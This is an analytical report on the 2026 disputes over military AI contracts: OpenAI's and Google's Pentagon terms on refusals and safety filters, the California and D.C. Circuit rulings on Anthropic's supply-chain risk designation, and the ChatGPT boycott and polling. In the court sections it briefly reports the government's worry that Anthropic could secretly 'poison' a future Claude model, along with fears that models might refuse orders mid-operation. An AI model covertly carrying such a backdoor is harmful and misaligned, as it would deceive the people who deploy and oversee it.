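OpenAI says its final contract doesn't contain the phrase "minimal refusal rates", but this is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Another document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to some version of that contract update. If the final contract does contain the phrase, that would weaken OpenAI's claim to control when its models refuse.

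OpenAI's remedies for a breach are uncertain too. By the time OpenAI terminated the contract, the Pentagon would already have used the model in a forbidden way. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can normally win only money. If the deal is an "other transaction agreement", as much of the reporting suggests, OpenAI has whatever remedies it negotiated. The government may also keep using a model after the developer ends the contract. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

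Competition limits OpenAI's leverage as well. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By his account, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards depends partly on its models staying better than those of less demanding suppliers.

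### The law as it stood at signing

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow the current standards even if it later loosens them. This would answer one of Amodei's main objections, that Hegseth can change the directive on autonomous weapons by himself.

The published text gives little support to the claim that the contract fixes the rules in place. It dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The requirement for human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years in the "National Security Act of 1947" and the "FISA Act of 1978" identify the statutes, and Congress has amended both since. An unpublished clause may fix the rules in place, but as Tillipman notes, nobody can assess how that would work without the full agreement.

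Even if the clause worked perfectly, it would preserve the gaps in current rules. The 2023 directive lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is appropriate. The clause could stop the Pentagon from relying on a later, weaker directive, but it couldn't add a requirement that the 2023 directive lacks. If Congress passed a stricter law, the Pentagon would have to obey it whatever the contract said.

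### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and says the Pentagon wants to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. It includes no contract text and doesn't mention limits on surveillance or weapons.

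The companies supply different things. Some provide computing infrastructure, and Nvidia offers open models that a customer can modify, according to TechSpot. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. OpenAI's main protection depends on OpenAI running the model. Once the Pentagon has its own copy of a model, the developer can do little to keep a filter in place, so any limits would have to come from the contract or from training that the Pentagon hasn't undone.

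Google's terms are the best known of the newer ones because The Information reported on them. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes wording that Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Unlike OpenAI's published clause, Google's mentions target selection, so it could cover a drone that receives its targets from a server.

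But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight condition might apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the contract could be read as allowing mass surveillance with suitable oversight. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it reportedly has to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised it as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

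Much less is known about the other agreements. In her letter of 6 July to Hegseth, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the permission for lawful operational use, despite earlier requests from Congress. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

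### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies in March 2026. Under the draft, a supplier would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts explains that the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. A small company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, would also have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even if it had bought access to the AI on standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

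The draft went further than the permission in OpenAI's published Pentagon terms. It also barred a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies, which would have settled Tillipman's question about filters in the government's favour.

GSA removed both provisions in June, though the new version was still a proposal. Jenner & Block, another law firm, reports that the revised licence covers only the purposes set out in each contract, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil that contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the new version also requires the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause. As of that draft, civilian agencies had not adopted the Pentagon's approach, and GSA was moving away from it.

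### Whether the suppliers' terms converged

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted "any lawful purpose" or similar terms for military use. Their safeguards appear to differ, since OpenAI claims full control of its filters and Google reportedly agreed to adjust its own on request. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms it got, but either the Pentagon didn't or Google accepted weaker ones.

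Having many suppliers probably helped the Pentagon get the broad permission, but it may not have been the main cause. Hegseth had already ordered officials to put the clause in every AI contract, and the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. Google's apparently weaker terms came two months after OpenAI's, which fits the idea that a buyer with more alternatives can demand more. But one comparison between partly known contracts can't establish that, and Google may have cared less about controlling its filters.

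Each acceptance also made the next one easier to defend. Fortune notes that Google could argue that other companies had also agreed and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

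## What the courts decided about penalising a supplier that refuses

The pressure on a developer to accept the Pentagon's terms depends partly on what the government may legally do if the developer refuses. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down most of the government's measures against Anthropic. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the one that now keeps Anthropic's Claude models out of Pentagon contracts.

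### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth signed two designation letters on 3 March, each under a different law. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that this led to two cases because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in a district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post of 27 February.

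Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Congress wrote it in 2010 because it feared global supply chains had left military networks open to attack.

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". A foreign manufacturer that hid a back door in a router would probably fit both definitions. The courts had to decide whether an American company that openly restricts its own product fits either.

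| Measure | Whom it cut off from Anthropic | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | The California court stopped agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" | Every company that does business with the military | Struck down, and the government concedes that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under § 3252 | Pentagon national security systems | Struck down |
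| Designation under § 4713 | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

By then the government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because it had no evidence that the company could reach a deployed model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't rely on checking them.

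That is a serious worry about AI in general, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's lack of trust set Anthropic apart, and that asking questions or insisting on its terms doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary.

She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memorandum, Michael counted its conduct in the press as part of the risk. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway, and Lin decided that it hadn't proved this.

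The government had also given Anthropic no proper notice or chance to respond before acting. This violated Fifth Amendment due process, because the measures damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. An emergency can justify acting before giving notice, but Lin saw no evidence of one. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

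The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's restrictions, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic lost some of its claims against individual agencies and one of its main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

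### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Much of the decision depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied ill intent, like "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the list. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, the majority took it to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

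Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. But he reasoned that its restrictions made manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk. The majority also avoided contradicting Lin about § 3252 this way, since it agreed that § 3252 required a bad motive.

The majority then asked whether Hegseth's assessment of the danger was reasonable, giving him extra deference because it concerned national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model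 refused to cooperate during an operation.

Lin had found both incidents less alarming, and neither involved a refusal by the military's version of Claude. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions were purely contractual, so it is unclear how often, if ever, that version would refuse an order because of them. The majority's argument is strongest when Anthropic has trained a model to refuse, and weaker when the software would not stop the Pentagon from breaking a promise.

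Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Her opinion argued from the text and history of § 4713 that Congress meant the law to cover "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon found unreasonable would certainly be a risk.

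### Speech or refusal

The different wording of the two laws explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the Constitution.

On due process, the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let it contest the exclusion. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and upheld it in early June. Lin, however, thought a later appeal was inadequate when nothing had prevented an earlier one.

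Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but the majority found no causal connection between that advocacy and the exclusion. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's critical essay in January, and acted only when the company finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this reasoning at length.

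Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was penalised for refusing the term or for criticising the Pentagon publicly, because Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the term, not if it kept talking to the press. Lin gave weight to a later filing in which government lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took this to mean that accepting the term wouldn't have prevented the designation. But that is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, and lawyers defending a decision may describe its reasons differently from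 the person who made it.

The breadth of the measures supports Lin's view. Wanting reliable military software could explain why Hegseth excluded Claude from Pentagon contracts, but not why Trump ordered housing and health agencies to stop using it, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those broader measures, which were not before the D.C. Circuit. The government may have excluded Claude from Pentagon contracts for a contractual reason and taken the other measures in retaliation.

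### A supplier's veto and a government's penalty

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

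Anthropic can reply that a restriction both sides sign isn't a veto, and that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. That argument is weaker for subcontractors. Suppose a missile manufacturer builds its design software around Claude. The Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still depend on Claude through the manufacturer. The government raised this problem in the California case, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontracts. Still, the problem gives the Pentagon a good reason to want a power that extends beyond its own purchases.

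The best argument on the other side is that a commitment may not hold when the buyer can also impose a penalty. A developer can promise its staff and the public that its models won't do something, but they can't rely much on that promise if the government can ruin the developer for keeping it. In the invented example of two sellers and one buyer, a fine can end a joint refusal that would otherwise continue. A government that can choose the size of the penalty could in principle overcome any commitment, including one that most voters support.

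Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition for a rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That overstates the ruling somewhat, because the secretary must still have a reasonable national security concern, which a dispute over invoice formats would be unlikely to raise. But a court that defers heavily on national security will probably accept most refusals that affect military operations as grounds for such a concern.

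The § 4713 designation is also a limited penalty. It excludes Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, which has nearly the same effect as the Pentagon choosing another supplier, except that it extends to subcontractors and carries a damaging label. Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban were the measures that could have ruined a company, and Lin blocked both.

### The government's interest in Mythos

Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help after the designation. On 7 April the company announced a project to use Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws, to protect important software. Ten days later Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

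Lin thought the government was unlikely to work this closely with a company it suspected of sabotage. Her point weakens the § 3252 designation, which depended on that suspicion, much more than the § 4713 designation. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, the Pentagon can regard Anthropic as honest and still consider its restrictions dangerous in combat. A refusal also does less harm when an analyst is looking for flaws in software than when a unit is under fire.

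Michael makes a similar distinction. In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", which left open whether it was using Claude for anything else.

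Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development". RedState, which is generally sympathetic to the administration, reports that the company allowed the military to use Claude for that purpose. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's stricter terms for commercial customers.

### How much harm the measures did

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government didn't rebut this in the California case, but it is a forecast by a company with an interest in winning its lawsuit.

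The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several agencies cut off access within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, though that doesn't mean they cancelled.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but found the amount unclear. The judges also cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers were "unaffected" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

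The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.4 billion in the second. The nine-month total is therefore roughly $33 billion, compared with the $18 billion Anthropic had reportedly expected for the whole year.

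These figures don't reflect the effect of the full set of measures, because Lin had blocked most of them since 26 March. But the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the figures show that Anthropic could prosper without Pentagon contracts, although a smaller developer that relied on government work might not. The Pentagon also hasn't enforced the exclusion as widely as it could. As of October, according to Steptoe, it still hadn't posted the formal order needed to do so.

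The evidence that the measures silenced anyone is weaker. In California, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the measures threatened open debate in their field, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. The D.C. Circuit said in April that Anthropic hadn't shown that its own speech was being chilled, and the company has continued to criticise the government. Lin could still rule for Anthropic because the legal test is whether the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness, not whether they silenced Anthropic.

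Court filings are also a poor way to tell whether the measures deterred criticism, because anyone too frightened to speak wouldn't have filed one. The measures didn't deter the OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Nobody appears to have compared how often AI companies criticised the Pentagon before and after February.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that the ruling conflicted with earlier cases and that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, backed the request along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

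The government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, summarises the government's argument that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That argument may be hard to defend, because the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a domestic supplier without showing any bad motive. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

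Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. Morse bases this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are a small sample.

### What another developer would risk

A developer and the Pentagon can each still refuse to do business with the other. The September ruling changes the possible consequences of a refusal when the military or a contractor already uses the developer's model. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A developer could therefore lose business with companies that use its model for Pentagon work, even if it had never signed a military contract.

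The California ruling offers suppliers limited protection against exclusion. Other courts don't have to follow one district judge's decision, and every challenge under § 4713 goes to the D.C. Circuit. Government lawyers who wanted to exclude another American supplier would have good reason to rely on § 4713 alone and avoid insulting the supplier. The ruling is more useful against a wider boycott, which the government didn't try to defend.

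The majority's definition of "manipulate" may also matter for companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's filters control how a model works much more directly than Anthropic's contractual bans did. The Pentagon has agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, so a designation seems unlikely for now. But if the Pentagon later wanted the filters removed, it could threaten OpenAI with the same law. Google would be less exposed to this threat because its terms reportedly give it less control over its filters.

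## The ChatGPT boycott, public opinion and staff protest

Anthropic faced consequences for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI also faced a backlash for accepting them. Some of OpenAI's customers left, a boycott campaign grew quickly, and employees of OpenAI and Google objected in public. Three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI said it would add new limits on surveillance.

### The first days in the app stores

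The most widely repeated figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number.

Lee gave only percentages, so the number of people involved is unknown. OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users worldwide that month, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). If, hypothetically, 100,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, Saturday's extra 295,000 deletions would equal about 0.03% of that total. The share of American users would be higher, but still small. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

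The surge in uninstalls lasted longer than a day. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days.

New downloads of ChatGPT in the US rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, which left Sunday's total about 6% below Thursday's. The app's daily US users also fell over the weekend, by 13% and then 5%, but Lee put them only 2% below the previous week, so much of that drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

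Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

Some of Claude's rise had other causes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reports that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and stayed in the top ten afterwards. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another data firm, attributes Claude's success mainly to a better product and advertising campaigns. However, Lee's data put Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. If those data are right, the last part of the climb coincided with the Pentagon dispute.

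### Where the boycott came from and what it counted

QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of the protest, began before the Pentagon deal. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, QuitGPT's organisers say that a political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, prompted the campaign. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, in September 2025. *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (Everything PR News, 2026) points out that the money was theirs, not OpenAI's.

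The organisers say one of the campaign's early Instagram posts got 20 million views. The Pentagon deal then gave them a second grievance and a much larger audience. They now want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and the industry's political groups, and they want OpenAI to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Someone who joined because of the donation may have no opinion about military contracts, so the size of the campaign is a poor measure of opposition to the deal.

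The campaign's totals also count more than lost customers. On 2 March, Euronews (2026) reported a total of 1.5 million, which covered people who had cancelled a subscription, shared the message or signed up on the website. Within days the total was 2.5 million. It included people who had only pledged to stop using the app or posted about the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the figure to the campaign's website, which described it as an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". A person who signed the petition and shared two posts might be counted more than once.

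Estimates of cancellations differ widely. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported, citing the campaign's website, that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. In the later interview with Psst, the organisers claimed 4.5 million supporters but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst did not verify either number.

The lower estimate, 200,000, is more plausible because it comes from people who had every reason to choose a high number. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million, so losing 200,000 would mean losing 0.4% of them. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year, less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026.

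### What happened after March

If the boycott had driven many people away from ChatGPT, its share of users should have fallen faster in March than before. Apptopia's estimates cover daily users of the leading chatbot apps on American phones:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share | Claude's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | Nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

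ChatGPT had been losing share since at least the previous August, mostly to Google's Gemini. It lost about 3.3 percentage points in February, nearly all of it before the deal. It lost about the same in March and only 0.6 in April. These figures show no sign of a sudden exodus, but the boycott may still have had an effect, since the decline might have slowed in March without it.

Claude's US daily users did rise abruptly, by 167% in March. Apptopia's head of research said the rise looked like "a step function, not a trend line". That fits a burst of publicity better than steady product improvement, which was Apptopia's earlier explanation. The dispute seems to have done more to introduce people to Claude than to make them give up ChatGPT.

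In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers. That is a little too strong, because Claude's US daily users had grown about twelvefold since the start of the year, so the number who used it without ChatGPT must have grown a great deal too. Some of them may have quit ChatGPT, and others may never have used it. Reuters (2026) reports a more direct measure from Sensor Tower, which found that Americans who already used ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter were spending 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later.

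ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower data in TechYes (2026). But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier. If both April figures cover the same countries, uninstalls per user were up by only about 30% that month.

No published data show how many of the people who deleted ChatGPT in late February came back, though OpenAI may know. Apptopia estimates that about a quarter of Americans who have stopped using AI apps start again in any given month, though not necessarily with the same app. Some boycotters have probably returned to ChatGPT.

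ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. Its app reached 1 billion monthly users in May, and on 29 September OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users across all versions of ChatGPT. Airefs (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by then, up from just over $20 billion in late 2025. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that OpenAI missed a target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but that deadline fell two months before the Pentagon deal.

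Claude's US daily users on phones peaked in June and were 12.4% lower by August, while monthly downloads had fallen 57% from their March high, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Other chatbot apps were also losing American users, so the decline doesn't show that people had stopped caring about the dispute. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply throughout, but this is weak evidence about the boycott because Claude is much stronger among businesses than on consumers' phones.

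### What Americans told pollsters

Three pollsters asked about the dispute within about two weeks. Morning Consult ran the first poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist, and Change Research asked two in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

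| Poll | Sample | Choice | Supports the company | Supports the military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | US adults | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | The company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US technology | 42%, with 23% for compromise | 17% |
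| Change Research, same poll | Same voters | Anthropic's position, or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% |

In every poll, more people sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon, but the questions were somewhat unfair to the Pentagon. It was asking to use the models for anything lawful, and none of the choices, as the pollsters describe them, included that word. "Any way it wants" sounds like a demand to be above the law. Change Research also told voters that Anthropic's rules were there "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support defence "without conditions". People might have answered differently if the Pentagon's position had been described as obeying laws passed by Congress.

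Question wording also affected results within the ITIF poll. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53% when the question mentioned military access as the alternative.

In the ITIF poll, taken the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinion on the government's tactics was already divided, with 45% opposing the use of emergency laws to force a company to comply and 35% in favour.

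By March the issue had become strongly partisan. YouGov found that Democrats favoured company restrictions by 64% to 10%, while Republicans opposed them by 47% to 24%. In the ITIF poll in February, 43% of Republicans had supported a company's right to restrict its technology. Trump publicly attacked Anthropic between the two polls, which may have changed some minds, but the polls used different questions.

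Some Trump voters told Change Research that a company that takes government money shouldn't dictate how the government uses its product, an argument that may be familiar to officials. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to hold its forks in their right hands. The comparison leaves out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it first bought Claude.

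People can support a company's right to set limits without trusting AI companies. When Morning Consult asked respondents whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. A quarter weren't sure.

People were more certain about the technology itself. In the ITIF poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between the parties. 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without oversight. Only 21% wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, although 71% supported research on them.

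Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, shares the public's doubts about AI's reliability but gives Anthropic little credit for raising them. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. She blamed Anthropic for years of exaggerated claims about its models, and the Pentagon for firing the people who would have advised against "stupid uses of technology".

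### Letters and departures

Staff protest began before OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. By 27 February, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter asked the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. At that point, Altman had been negotiating with the Pentagon for two days.

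The letter, titled *We Will Not Be Divided*, accused the Pentagon of using each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," it said (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Much the same is true in the invented example of two sellers and one buyer, where joint refusal is stable only while each seller is confident that the other will refuse too. But the signatories could vouch only for themselves. Google's management could learn little about what Altman would sign that night from the opposition of 50 OpenAI engineers.

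The letter soon had over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google employees and the rest from OpenAI employees, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. By 10 March it had nearly 900. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had voiced support for Anthropic's position, and more than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to him asking for the same limits on Gemini, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters.

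Signing a letter takes less sacrifice than quitting, and few people are known to have quit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 March that OpenAI had lost "at least one" employee this way. Others may have left without giving a public reason, and no count of departures would include candidates who turned down jobs.

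Google's staff had achieved much more in 2018, when their protests over Project Maven helped to produce the company's promise not to build weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that when Google made its own deal with the Pentagon in spring 2026, the only organised opposition was a letter with around a thousand signatures. Another person interviewed said that Google had learnt from Maven to restrict internal communication. It closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find one another.

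### When boycotts work

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, has studied why some companies give in to boycotts. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, examined 177 companies that activists had targeted in the United States between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of these boycotts won some concession, according to Kellogg. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample includes only those that a major national newspaper had covered.

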